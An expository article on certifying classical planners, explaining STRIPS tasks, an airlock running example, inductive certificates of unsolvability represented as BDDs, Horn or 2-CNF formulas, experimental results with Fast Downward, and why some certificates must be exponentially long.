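# Certificates of unsolvability and optimality from classical planners

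## Planning tasks and the claims a planner makes

Classical planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing sequences of actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of a starting situation, the available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Planning is called "classical" when it makes the simplifying assumptions that the planner has full knowledge of the situation and that each action has exactly one outcome. *Certifying Planning Systems* (Eriksson, 2019) uses parcel delivery as an example: the starting situation records where the packages and trucks are, the goal records where the packages should end up, and the actions are loading, driving and unloading.

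Sometimes no such sequence exists, and a planner can report that too. Some planners also output a certificate, which is data that an independent program, the checker, can use to confirm the report. A certificate of unsolvability shows that no sequence of actions reaches the goal. A certificate of optimality shows that no sequence reaches the goal at lower total cost than the one the planner found. Unsolvability can be the desired result when the "goal" is something that must never happen, such as an airlock with both doors open, because the certificate then proves that no sequence of the modelled actions leads there.

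### STRIPS planning tasks

Most work on planning certificates uses STRIPS, a formalism that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971. A STRIPS planning task has four parts: a finite set V of true-or-false variables, a finite set A of actions, an initial state I and a goal G. A state is the set of variables that are true, so a task with n variables has 2ⁿ states, including any that no sequence of actions can reach from I. The goal is also a set of variables, and every state that contains all of them is a goal state.

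Each action a consists of preconditions pre(a), add effects add(a), delete effects del(a) and a non-negative cost. The action is applicable in a state s if all its preconditions are true there, that is, if pre(a) ⊆ s. Applying it produces the successor state

s[a] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which means that the delete effects become false, the add effects become true and everything else stays as it was.

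A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state I to a goal state, with each action applicable in the state reached by the actions before it. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A plan is optimal if no other plan costs less, and a task is unsolvable if it has no plan. Costs don't affect whether a plan exists, so *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) leaves them out of its definition.

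### The airlock task

The running example is an airlock with an inner and an outer door. It has four variables (in-open, in-closed, out-open and out-closed) and four actions, each with cost 1:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-inner | in-closed, out-closed | in-open | in-closed |
| open-outer | in-closed, out-closed | out-open | out-closed |
| close-inner | in-open | in-closed | in-open |
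| close-outer | out-open | out-closed | out-open |

Both doors start closed, so the initial state is {in-closed, out-closed}. The goal is the forbidden condition {in-open, out-open}. Each door needs two variables because a STRIPS precondition can only require a variable to be true, so "the outer door is not open" has to be expressed as the separate fact out-closed.

Four variables give 16 states, and the actions can reach 3 of them:

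- {in-closed, out-closed}, the initial state;
- {in-open, out-closed}, after open-inner;
- {in-closed, out-open}, after open-outer.

In the initial state, only the two opening actions are applicable. Once a door is open, the only applicable action is to close it, which leads back to the initial state. Of the 13 unreachable states, one describes an airlock with both doors open. The other 12 don't describe a possible airlock, because in each of them at least one door is both open and closed or is neither. The goal holds in four states, all of them unreachable, so the task is unsolvable.

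### From PDDL files to a finite task

People usually write planning tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, rather than variable by variable. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) defined the language for that year's planning competition. *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a PDDL task as two files. The domain file gives the object types, the predicates and the action schemas, which are actions with parameters in place of particular objects. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Many problem files can share one domain file.

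Grounding turns the two files into a finite task by substituting objects for parameters in every possible way. A domain file for the airlock might have predicates open(d) and closed(d), a schema close(d), and a schema open(d, e) that opens door d if d and e are both closed. With the objects inner and outer, the two predicates yield the four variables. The schema open(d, e) yields four actions, but only two belong in the task. In open(outer, outer), both preconditions require only that the outer door is closed, so this action could open the outer door while the inner one is open. The schema therefore needs a further precondition that d and e are different doors. If the modeller omits it, the forbidden condition, with both doors open, becomes reachable.

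A schema with k parameters has up to nᵏ instances over n objects, which makes grounding a bottleneck. Canonaco and colleagues report that full grounding of eight tasks from the farming domain Agricola produced 678,000 actions on average and took 103 seconds. Partial grounding avoids some of this work by keeping only the parts of a task that look useful. Any plan for the reduced task is also a plan for the original, but the reduction may have removed every plan. In the variant that Canonaco and colleagues tested, a language model deleted objects, actions and predicates that it classified as irrelevant, and 36 of the 175 reduced tasks could no longer yield a valid plan for the original. An "unsolvable" verdict on a reduced task therefore does not establish whether the full task is solvable.

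Planners also regroup variables during translation. The method in Helmert (2009), *Concise finite-domain representations for PDDL planning tasks*, looks for groups of facts, no two of which can be true at once, and merges each group into one variable with several values. For the airlock, in-open and in-closed would become two values of one variable for the inner door. Two such variables remove the 12 meaningless states from the original 16, leaving 4.

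### Search, estimates and sets of states

The most common approach to finding optimal plans is A* search. A* keeps a list of open states, which it has reached but not yet examined. For each open state s it stores g(s), the cost of the lowest-cost path to s found so far, and h(s), an estimate of the remaining cost. At every step it removes the state with the lowest sum f = g + h and generates all its successors. It adds a successor to the list unless it has already found a path to that state with the same or lower cost. The search ends when it removes a goal state or when the list is empty.

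The heuristic h is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Admissibility makes the answer optimal. Suppose A* removes a goal state that it reached at cost B. Every state still on the list has g + h of at least B, and since h is never too high, no path through any of them can reach the goal at a cost below B. If an admissible estimate for a state s is infinite, no goal state is reachable from s, and the planner can discard s.

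Planners usually compute h by solving an easier version of the task. The delete relaxation ignores all delete effects, so facts that become true stay true. *Towards Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning* (Röger, 2017) gives the example of a truck that drives from A to B. In the relaxed task, the truck is then at both A and B, so it can bring a package back without another trip.

The heuristic h-max adds a second simplification, which is to price a set of variables at the cost of its most expensive member. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, define it by three cases for a state s and a set W of variables:

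- h-max(s, W) = 0 if all variables in W are true in s;
- if W contains just one variable v, and v is false in s, then h-max(s, W) is the minimum of cost(a) + h-max(s, pre(a)) over all actions a that add v;
- otherwise h-max(s, W) is the maximum of h-max(s, {v}) over the variables v in W.

The estimate for s is h-max(s, G). In the initial state of the airlock, in-open and out-open each cost 1, so the estimate is 1, but the true remaining cost is infinite. The estimate is too low because opening the inner door in the relaxed task leaves in-closed true, so the interlock no longer prevents the outer door from opening. From {in-open, out-closed} the estimate is 2, with 1 for closing the inner door and 1 for opening the outer door.

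A* with h-max still gets the right answer. It starts with the initial state at f = 0 + 1 and generates the two states with one door open, each at f = 1 + 2. From either of them, the only action leads back to the initial state at cost 2, which is higher than the known cost of 0. The open list is now empty, so the planner reports that no plan exists.

A pattern database instead simplifies the task by keeping a chosen subset P of the variables, the pattern, and removing all others from the states, the actions and the goal. Before the search, the planner computes the goal distance of every state in this smaller task and stores the results in a table. During the search, it reduces each state s to s ∩ P and looks up the distance. Any plan for the full task also solves the smaller one at the same cost, so the stored distance is never too high. For the airlock, the pattern {in-open, out-open} leaves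 the opening actions with no preconditions and gives an estimate of 2. Larger patterns do little better here, because if even one of the four variables is missing, the smaller task has a plan and the estimate stays finite.

Sets of states are often far too large to list, but a planner can represent a set by a logical formula over the variables that is true in exactly the states in the set. A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores such a formula as a graph. Each inner node tests one variable and has one outgoing edge for true and one for false, and every path ends in "yes" or "no". All paths test variables in the same order, and the graph contains no redundant or duplicate nodes.

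The set of airlock states in which the doors are not both open needs two inner nodes. The top node tests in-open. If in-open is false, the state is in the set. If it is true, the second node tests out-open, and the state is in the set exactly when out-open is false. These two nodes represent 12 of the 16 states. With forty more variables in the task, they would represent 12 × 2⁴⁰ states, because a variable that a path does not test may take either value.

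For a fixed variable order, equivalent formulas have the same BDD, which makes comparisons fast. A program can check whether one set lies inside another by building the BDD for "in the first set and outside the second" and testing whether it is the constant "no". Eriksson explains that a bad variable order can make a BDD exponentially larger than a good one, and that joining many BDDs can take exponential time even though joining two is fast.

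### Three claims

Dold and colleagues say an optimal planner makes three promises: its plans are correct, no plans with lower cost exist, and any task it reports as unsolvable is unsolvable. Some of these claims are much easier to check than others.

A checker can verify that a sequence of actions is a plan without any evidence beyond the sequence itself. In a solvable variant of the airlock, the inner door starts open and the goal is out-open. The planner outputs close-inner, open-outer. A checker starts from {in-open, out-closed}, confirms that close-inner is applicable, and computes the next state, {in-closed, out-closed}. It then confirms that open-outer is applicable, computes {in-closed, out-open}, and confirms that this state contains out-open. The check takes time polynomial in the size of the plan and the task. Two validators, VAL and INVAL, are routinely used for this in research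 and in planning competitions. Even such simple programs can have bugs. Eriksson reports that Mohammad Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich found rare ones in both validators while building a formally verified validator.

The claim that no plan exists is about all sequences of actions, and even the airlock task has infinitely many, since the doors can open and close forever. Executing sequences therefore cannot prove the claim. The planner's output doesn't prove it either, because a planner prints "unsolvable" both when it has examined every reachable state and when a bug has made it miss some. For example, if a bug made the planner skip close-inner in the solvable variant, it would find no applicable action in the initial state and report "unsolvable".

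Proving a plan optimal requires showing that it works, which is easy, and that no lower-cost plan exists, which is hard. Executing close-inner, open-outer shows that a plan of cost 2 exists, but not that there is no plan of cost 1. In this small task, a reader can rule out a plan of cost 1 at once, since close-inner is the only action applicable at the start and it leaves the outer door closed. In a large task, there may be too many lower-cost candidates to inspect. A planner whose heuristic mistakenly overestimates costs can return a suboptimal plan, and VAL will still accept that plan as valid.

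### Competition rules in place of proofs

For a long time, planning researchers had little reason to worry about false reports of unsolvability. Eriksson notes that almost all tasks in the International Planning Competitions up to 2014 were solvable, and that the exceptions were mostly accidents. Interest in unsolvable tasks grew after Christer Bäckström, Peter Jonsson and Simon Ståhlberg showed in 2013 that the leading planners did poorly on them. In 2016, researchers held a competition solely on detecting unsolvability.

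The Unsolvability IPC's page, *Unsolvability International Planning Competition*, gives the rules. A planner had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory for each task and had to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". Only correctly identified unsolvable tasks earned points. To avoid rewarding planners that answered "unsolvable" whenever a task looked hard, the organisers included solvable tasks with no obvious syntactic difference from the unsolvable ones. A planner that called a solvable task "unsolvable" was disqualified from that entire domain.

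The rule discourages guessing, but it can only catch errors on tasks known to be solvable. A planner that reaches "unsolvable" by faulty reasoning keeps its points if the task happens to be unsolvable. Röger accepts this for a competition but argues that real-world use requires a way to verify the answer itself. Software bugs are one reason, and Eriksson and colleagues add hardware faults and malice. *Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning* (2020), a tutorial by the same three researchers, describes a case where the person who runs the planner gains from the answer. A supplier of antenna towers tells an internet provider that it needs at least x towers, and supports this claim with a tool that reports "unsolvable" for any smaller number.

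Claims of optimality raised the same difficulty earlier. The competitions have had a track for optimal planners since 2004. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) describes how organisers tried to confirm the optimal costs. They wrote domain-specific solvers and ran them with generous resources, or they proved lower bounds by hand. Neither method works for a domain that nobody has studied.

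### Certifying algorithms

The general remedy, which comes from outside planning, is to use a certifying algorithm. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines this as an algorithm that produces, with each output, an easily checked proof that no bug has corrupted that output. For an input x, the program returns an answer y and a witness, or certificate, w. The checker receives all three and accepts only if w proves that y is correct for x.

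Their introductory example is testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices can be coloured with two colours so that every edge joins different colours. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, while a certifying program also gives a colouring with "yes" and a cycle of odd length with "no". Colours must alternate along a cycle, which is impossible if its length is odd, so one such cycle rules out every two-colouring. The user only has to understand this argument, and does not have to know that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd cycle.

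Certifying algorithms fall between testing and full verification. Tests cover inputs chosen in advance, whose answers are already known. A formal proof of the program covers all inputs, but is often impractical for a large and heavily optimised planner. A certifying algorithm produces a certificate that can be checked for each input it is run on. The program may still contain bugs, but if the certificate passes the check, the answer for that input is correct. If the check fails, the answer may be wrong or only the certificate may be, so a rejected certificate of unsolvability does not show that a plan exists.

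For planning, Mugdan and colleagues ask five properties of a certificate:

- **Soundness**: if the checker accepts a certificate, the claim is true.
- **Completeness**: every true claim of the relevant kind has a certificate.
- **Efficient generation**: producing certificates adds at most a polynomial overhead to the planner's running time.
- **Efficient verification**: the checker's running time is polynomial in the size of its input, which includes the certificate.
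- **Generality**: many different planning algorithms can produce certificates of this type.

An empty certificate is sound and complete if the checker solves the whole task again, but it is useless. Efficient verification rules this out by requiring the checker to run in time polynomial in the size of its input. It does not limit the size of the certificate. Eriksson allows certificates exponential in the size of the task, and relies on efficient generation to tie their size to the planner's own running time. She also points out that the properties compete, since a format that suits many planners may add more overhead to each than a format designed for that planner alone.

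A plain list of all reachable states can certify unsolvability, since a checker can confirm that it contains the initial state and no goal state, and that no action leads from a listed state to an unlisted one. The list has three entries for the airlock, but 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, for a task with thirty independent airlocks. A planner that explores states one by one has to visit all of them anyway, so writing them down adds little work. A planner that uses BDDs can represent the same set with a few nodes per airlock and never lists its members, so writing the list would take exponentially more work than the search.

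## Closed sets of states as proofs that a goal cannot be reached

A checker can confirm that a task is unsolvable by using any set of states that includes the initial state, includes no goal state and that no action leads out of. Most states in the set may be unreachable, so the checker does not need the exact set of reachable states. The certificates of Eriksson and colleagues rely on this fact. It is useful because a larger set that meets these conditions may have a short description when the exact set of reachable states does not.

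*Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) illustrates the idea with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a person can push boxes but not pull them. Once a box is against an outer wall, the person can push it along the wall but never away from it. The states with the box against that wall therefore form a set that no action leaves. If the box has to end up away from that wall, the puzzle has no solution from any of these states. This can be shown without working out which squares the box and the person can reach.

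### Inductive certificates

A set S of states is inductive if every action that is applicable in a state of S leads to a state that is also in S. An inductive certificate for a task is a set S of states with three properties:

1. S contains the initial state I.
2. S contains no goal state.
3. S is inductive.

A task has an inductive certificate exactly when it is unsolvable. If a certificate exists, any sequence of actions applicable from I starts in S by property 1, and by property 3 each action leads from a state in S to a state in S. The final state is therefore in S, so by property 2 it is not a goal state and the sequence is not a plan.

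For the other direction, suppose the task is unsolvable and let R be the set of all states reachable from I, including I. R contains no goal state, because a reachable goal state would give a plan. R is also inductive, because any successor of a reachable state is reachable. R is therefore an inductive certificate.

The smallest certificate is R, since an inductive set that contains I must contain everything reachable from I. The largest is the set of all states from which no goal state is reachable. There may be many others in between, and the union or intersection of any two certificates is again a certificate. A planner can choose whichever has the shortest description.

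Eriksson explains why the definition does not require R itself. If all 2ⁿ states of a task are reachable, the constant formula "true" describes R, but a checker that confirmed this by searching from I would have to visit all 2ⁿ states. A checker can test the three properties of a certificate without searching.

Model checking, which verifies that a hardware or software system cannot reach an error state, uses the same idea. Eriksson cites a 2015 model checker by Conchon, Mebsout and Zaïdi that outputs a formula, called an invariant, which holds initially, remains true after every step of the system, and implies that the system is safe.

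### An invariant for the airlock

The set of states in which the doors are not both open is the obvious candidate for the airlock task, but it is not inductive. It has 12 of the 16 states, including the initial state, and contains no goal state. However, it contains {in-closed, out-closed, out-open}, in which the outer door is both open and closed. Both preconditions of open-inner hold in that state, and applying the action gives {in-open, out-closed, out-open}, in which both doors are open.

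No sequence of actions reaches that inconsistent state, so the task is still unsolvable. The trouble is that the candidate set is too large. Adding the requirement that no door is both open and closed removes the inconsistent states and leaves three conditions:

- in-open and out-open are not both true;
- in-open and in-closed are not both true;
- out-open and out-closed are not both true.

Each door can now be open, closed or neither, which gives nine combinations. Excluding the one with both doors open leaves eight states. Three of them are the reachable states, and in the other five at least one door is neither open nor closed.

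This set is inductive. Open-inner requires in-closed and out-closed, so the conditions force in-open and out-open to be false. Within the set, open-inner is therefore applicable only in the initial state, and the successor {in-open, out-closed} is also in the set. Close-inner requires in-open, so out-open must be false. Afterwards in-closed is true and both "open" variables are false, which satisfies all three conditions. The same arguments apply to open-outer and close-outer with the doors exchanged.

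These conditions also work in larger tasks. Suppose a task has thirty independent airlocks, and the forbidden condition is that both doors of one particular airlock are open. The same three conditions on that airlock are enough, and the other 116 variables can take any values. The certificate therefore uses three short conditions to describe an enormous set of states, most of them unreachable.

A planner can find the extra conditions by itself. The heuristic h-max fails to detect that the airlock task is unsolvable because it considers variables one at a time. The heuristic h2, from a family that Patrik Haslum and Héctor Geffner introduced in 2000, applies the same reasoning to pairs of variables. A pair counts as reachable if both variables are true initially or if some action can produce it. An action can produce a pair by making both variables true, or by making one true while the other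 was already true and stays true. In either case, every pair of variables that must be true beforehand must also be reachable.

In the airlock, the pair {in-closed, out-closed} is true initially. Open-inner then produces {in-open, out-closed}, and open-outer produces {in-closed, out-open}. No action can produce {in-open, in-closed} or {out-open, out-closed}, because each action that adds one variable of either pair deletes the other. Open-inner could produce {in-open, out-open} only if it were applicable with the outer door already open, which would require the unreachable pair {out-open, out-closed}. Open-outer would likewise require {in-open, in-closed}. The computation ends with three unreachable pairs, which are the three conditions of the invariant. One of these pairs is the goal, so h2 assigns the initial state an infinite estimate.

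### What the checker tests

In a certificate, the planner describes S by a logical formula φ, which is true in exactly the states in S. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the airlock invariant is

φ = (¬in-open ∨ ¬out-open) ∧ (¬in-open ∨ ¬in-closed) ∧ (¬out-open ∨ ¬out-closed).

The checker reads the planning task and φ, and runs one test for each property of a certificate. To test the initial state, it evaluates φ with the variable values in I. In the airlock's initial state, both "open" variables are false, so every bracket is true.

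The goal check tests whether φ implies that at least one goal variable is false. In the airlock, that condition is ¬in-open ∨ ¬out-open, which is the first bracket of φ.

The test for inductiveness is more involved, because it concerns two states at once, one before an action and one after it. For every variable v, the checker introduces a second variable v′, read "v primed", which stands for the value of v after the action. For each action a it then builds a transition formula τ(a) by joining the following parts with "and":

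- v, for every v in pre(a);
- v′, for every v in add(a);
- ¬v′, for every v in del(a) that is not in add(a);
- v ↔ v′, meaning that v and v′ have the same value, for every variable that a neither adds nor deletes.

The formula φ ∧ τ(a) is true for exactly those pairs of states in which the earlier state is in S and a leads from it to the later one. Replacing every variable in φ with its primed version gives φ′, which is true when the later state is in S. The checker tests whether φ ∧ τ(a) implies φ′. If the implication holds for every action, S is inductive.

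For open-inner, the transition formula is

in-closed ∧ out-closed ∧ in-open′ ∧ ¬in-closed′ ∧ (out-open ↔ out-open′) ∧ (out-closed ↔ out-closed′).

Since out-closed is true, the third bracket of φ makes out-open false, and so out-open′ is false. That makes the first and third brackets of φ′ true. The second is true because in-closed′ is false. The weaker candidate, which consists of the first bracket alone, allows out-open and out-closed to both be true. The implication then fails for the pair of states in the counterexample above.

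The checker builds the transition formulas from the task rather than taking them from the planner, so a planner's mistake in applying an action cannot affect them. Eriksson's thesis also shortens the test by creating a second version of only the variables that an action changes. For example, open-inner requires extra variables for in-open and in-closed but none for the outer door.

### Formulas that keep the tests fast

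For arbitrary formulas, these tests could be as hard as the original problem. Even deciding whether a formula is true in at least one state is NP-complete, so a short certificate could take exponentially long to check. Eriksson and colleagues therefore worked out which operations the three tests need and looked for types of formula for which all of these operations take polynomial time. They concentrated on BDDs, Horn formulas and 2-CNF formulas.

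With BDDs, the checker evaluates φ by following a single path. The BDD for "φ and ψ" has at most as many nodes as the product of the two original sizes, and negating a BDD only swaps its "yes" and "no" ends. With these two operations the checker can test whether φ implies ψ, that is, whether the set φ describes lies inside the set ψ describes. Each v′ has to come directly after v in the variable order, because a BDD that tested all the unprimed variables first would need a separate branch for every combination of their values before it could compare them with the primed ones.

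A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is a set of clauses joined by "and". A Horn formula is a CNF formula in which each clause contains at most one unnegated variable, and a 2-CNF formula is one in which each clause contains at most two literals. The airlock invariant is both, because each of its clauses consists of two negated variables.

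To decide whether a Horn formula can be true, a program repeatedly finds clauses that consist of a single unnegated variable, sets those variables to true and simplifies the rest. If this empties a clause, the formula is contradictory. Otherwise, once no such clauses remain, setting all other variables to false makes the formula true. For 2-CNF, a program treats each clause "x or y" as two implications, "if not x, then y" and "if not y, then x", and represents them as arrows between literals. The formula is contradictory exactly when the arrows lead from some variable to its negation and back.

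The checker can reduce implications to these procedures. To test whether φ ∧ τ(a) implies φ′, it takes each clause of φ′ separately, adds the clause's negation to φ ∧ τ(a), and tests whether the result is contradictory. Negating a clause gives a list of single literals, so the result is still a Horn or 2-CNF formula. The airlock has three clauses and four actions, so checking whether the set is inductive takes twelve small tests.

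The representations differ in what else a program can do with them in polynomial time, as Eriksson's comparison shows:

| Operation | BDD | Horn | 2-CNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether a state is in the set | yes | yes | yes |
| Test whether one set lies inside another | yes | yes | yes |
| Intersect two sets | yes | yes | yes |
| Intersect any number of sets | no | yes | yes |
| Unite two sets | yes | no | no |
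| Form the complement | yes | no | no |

These representations also suit different sets of states. A BDD with 2n + 1 nodes can represent the states in which an odd number of n variables are true, while any CNF formula for this set needs exponentially many clauses. Conversely, h2 always yields a 2-CNF formula of moderate size, but the BDD for that formula can be exponentially large. Neither Horn nor 2-CNF formulas can describe every set. For example, no Horn formula is equivalent to "a or b".

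### Certificates in several pieces

A planner often has many inductive sets that each have a short description, but whose union or intersection does not. Röger points out that a single BDD for a union may be exponentially larger than the BDDs for its parts. Eriksson and colleagues therefore allow a certificate to consist of a family of sets whose union, or intersection, is an inductive certificate. The checker tests the family piece by piece, considering only a small number r of sets at a time.

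An r-disjunctive certificate is a family of sets of states whose union is an inductive set. At least one member must contain the initial state, and no member may contain a goal state. For every member S and every action a, some r or fewer members must together contain all states that a can lead to from S.

An r-conjunctive certificate uses the intersection of its members. Every member must contain the initial state, and some group of at most r members must have an intersection that contains no goal state. For every member S and every action a, there must also be a group of at most r members such that a always leads from their intersection into S.

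The airlock invariant is a 1-conjunctive certificate if each of its three conditions counts as a separate set. One condition is that the doors are not both open. Because open-inner requires the outer door to be closed, it can violate this condition only from a state in which the outer door is both open and closed. The condition on the outer door rules out such states, so it is the one member needed for open-inner. Likewise, open-outer needs only the condition on the inner door. The closing actions cannot make both doors open. For each of the two conditions on individual doors, the actions on that door establish the condition and the actions on the other door leave it unchanged.

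For a fixed r, the checker can try all combinations of up to r members in polynomial time, although the number of combinations grows roughly as the size of the family to the power r. Without a bound on r, no polynomial method can check certificates that are unions of arbitrarily many Horn or 2-CNF sets, unless P = NP. The 2017 paper allows Horn and 2-CNF formulas in disjunctive certificates only for r = 1. Eriksson's thesis extends this to every fixed r by multiplying out the union of r formulas into a single CNF formula.

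### How planners produce their certificates

A planner that searches without a heuristic visits every state in R before it reports "unsolvable", and it can convert R into a BDD in polynomial time.

Symbolic search, which represents sets of states as BDDs, needs even less extra work to produce a certificate. When a forward search ends, its BDD of all reached states is the certificate. A backward search starts from the goal states and collects every state from which a goal state is reachable. If the initial state is not in this set, the set's complement is a certificate. In the airlock task, a backward search starts with four goal states and finds two more, each with one door that is both open and closed. The complement has 10 states and is the largest certificate for this task. A bidirectional search can use the certificate from whichever direction finishes first.

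A planner that uses a heuristic discards every state with an infinite estimate without examining its successors, so the states it examined no longer form an inductive set. Each discarded state therefore needs its own certificate, which is an inductive set that contains the state but no goal state.

For heuristics based on the delete relaxation, such as h-max, let U be the set of variables that can never become true in the relaxed task when it starts from the discarded state. The certificate is the set of all states in which every variable in U is false. An action applicable in such a state has no preconditions in U, so all its preconditions can become true in the relaxed task. Its add effects can then become true too, so none of them is in U. Its delete effects only make variables false. The set is therefore inductive, and it contains no goal state because an infinite estimate means that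 U includes a goal variable.

Suppose the inner door has jammed open, so the task has no close-inner action, and the goal is to open the outer door. No action is applicable in {in-open, out-closed}, even in the relaxed task, so U is {in-closed, out-open}. The formula ¬in-closed ∧ ¬out-open describes four states and proves that the goal cannot be reached. The common delete-relaxation heuristics all give infinite estimates to the same states, so the construction works for all of these heuristics. For h2, the certificate excludes the unreachable pairs, as in the intact airlock.

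Merge-and-shrink generalizes pattern databases. It builds a small version of the task's state space by merging in variables step by step, and keeps it small by treating some states as identical. It uses the distance to the goal in this small version as its estimate. A single set can prove that the goal is unreachable from every state this heuristic discards, because the heuristic is consistent: h(s) ≤ cost(a) + h(s[a]) for every applicable action a. If h(s) is infinite, h(s[a]) is infinite too, because the cost of a is finite. The set of all states with infinite estimates is therefore inductive. If the heuristic merges in one variable at a time, a planner can turn its tables into a BDD for this set in linear time.

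Practical versions of merge-and-shrink often deviate from the theory by also assigning infinity to states found to be unreachable from the initial state, even if the goal is reachable from them. This does not affect the search, but the states with infinite estimates may then include solvable ones and no longer form a certificate. Eriksson and colleagues had to switch this feature off.

A* combines these pieces into one 1-disjunctive certificate. The family contains a set {s} for every state s that the search expanded, along with the heuristic's inductive sets for the states it discarded. Applying an action in an expanded state leads to a single successor, which the search has either expanded or discarded, so some set in the family contains it. Applying an action in a state from one of the heuristic's sets leads to a state in the same set. A* with h-max expands all three reachable states of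 the airlock and discards none, so its certificate has three sets of one state each.

Another Sokoban puzzle in the 2018 paper shows how much a heuristic can reduce the search. A blind search has to consider eleven box positions in three rows. If a heuristic provides one inductive set for "the box is in the upper row" and another for "the box is in the lower row", A* only expands the states in which the box has not yet moved. The certificate then consists of those individual states and the two sets for the rows.

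Putting all the expanded states into one set would make the certificate shorter, but it would usually break the 1-disjunctive property. A single action might lead from one expanded state to another, and from a second expanded state to a discarded state, so no single member would contain all the successors. All members must also use the same representation and, for BDDs, the same variable order. A search that uses both merge-and-shrink and h2 therefore has no certificate of this kind in general, but proofs built from rules about dead states can handle such a search.

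Some methods look for inductive sets directly. Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner (2016), in *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends*, call a formula a trap if, once true, it stays true whichever applicable actions are taken. Their Trapper algorithm computes traps before the search starts. Each trap is a list of small combinations of variables, and a state satisfies the trap if every variable in at least one combination is true. Lipovetzky and colleagues report that Trapper's running time is exponential in k, the maximum size of a combination.

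Trapper uses h2 to find pairs of variables that can never be true together, and keeps only combinations that conflict with the goal through such a pair. The trap alone is not a certificate, because it may contain goal states in which both variables of a pair are true. Eriksson and colleagues exclude these goal states by adding the conditions from h2 to each combination. Each resulting formula is both Horn and 2-CNF, and together the formulas form a 1-disjunctive certificate for all the states that Trapper rules out. If the initial state is one of these states, the certificate proves that the whole task is unsolvable. If not, a search can still use Trapper to discard states. Writing the certificate takes quadratic time because each formula repeats all the conditions from h2.

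Dold and colleagues later wrote that such unsolvability certificates cover a very diverse range of planning algorithms. The 2017 paper left open the case of partial-order reduction, in which a planner skips some orderings of actions that do not interfere with each other. It described the technique as a good candidate for certification because several published versions had turned out to be flawed.

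### The 2017 experiment

To measure the overhead of certificates in practice, Eriksson and colleagues extended the planner Fast Downward to produce BDD certificates for A* with h-max and with merge-and-shrink, and wrote a separate checker. Their benchmark had 702 unsolvable tasks, including those from the 2016 unsolvability competition. The planner had 30 minutes and 2 GiB of memory for each task, whether or not it was producing certificates, and the checker had 4 hours and 2 GiB. In her 2019 thesis, Eriksson repeated the experiment on 697 tasks with the same time limits and 3.5 GiB of memory.

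| Experiment | Heuristic | Solved without certificates | Solved with a certificate | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | h-max | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| 2017 | merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |
| 2019 | h-max | 225 | 175 | 146 |
| 2019 | merge-and-shrink | 242 | 207 | 187 |

The checker found no invalid certificate in either experiment. In 2017, certificate production succeeded for 64% of the tasks the planner could solve with h-max and 86% of those it could solve with merge-and-shrink. After both production and checking, 58% of the "unsolvable" answers with h-max and 70% of those with merge-and-shrink had a verified proof. These percentages cover only the tasks the planner could solve, which made up less than a third of the benchmark.

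The results varied widely between domains. With h-max, the planner solved 54 tasks from the transport domain NoMystery but certified only 20. In a sliding-tile domain, all ten tasks it solved received verified certificates.

H-max is quick to compute, so the planner gets through many states, and each discarded state needs its own BDD. Most of its losses in the 2019 experiment came from the time limit. Merge-and-shrink spends much of its time preparing its tables and needs only one BDD for all the states it discards, but the BDDs for the expanded states took up a lot of memory. Eriksson tried writing these BDDs straight to a file. With merge-and-shrink, this raised the number of certificates from 207 to 214, but the number verified only from 187 to 189. The files were on average more than twice as large, because the BDDs could no longer share nodes.

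Certificate sizes in the 2019 experiment ranged from a few KiB to just over 8.5 GiB, with an average of about 530 MiB. Checking time grew roughly in proportion to size, but only because the planner supplied a file of hints listing which set in the family contains each successor of an expanded state. Without hints, the checker has to search the family for each successor, and the time grows with the square of the number of sets. In the experiment, the checker without hints verified only 66 of the 175 certificates for h-max and 114 of the 207 for merge-and-shrink. A wrong hint can't make a false certificate pass, because the checker still tests that the successor is in the named set.

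### Why some certificates must be long

No representation can keep certificates short for every unsolvable task unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. This follows from a result in Bylander (1994), *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, which proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in this class, because every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time.

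Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization B7. Computational Complexity of Planning*, sketch a two-part proof that planning is PSPACE-complete. First, planning is in PSPACE because a program that guesses one action at a time needs to store only the current state and a counter, and Savitch's theorem removes the need for guessing. Second, any computation with polynomial memory can be translated into a planning task. The variables record the machine's internal state, the position of its read-write head and the symbol in every memory cell. Each action carries out one step of the computation, and the goal is that the machine accepts its input.

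Bylander showed that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions, both positive, and at most two effects. The four airlock actions satisfy these limits. Combining many simple actions is therefore enough to make the problem this hard.

Unless NP equals PSPACE, some unsolvable tasks have no certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has such a certificate, so if every unsolvable task had one, deciding whether a task is unsolvable would be in NP. That problem is PSPACE-complete, because deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete and a program can decide unsolvability by reversing the answer. Every problem in PSPACE would then be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Researchers generally believe that they are not, although nobody has proved it.

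If NP and PSPACE differ, then for any format with polynomial-time checking, no polynomial in the size of the task bounds the length of the shortest certificates for all unsolvable tasks. Checking BDD or Horn certificates can still be efficient, because the time allowed grows with the size of the certificate.

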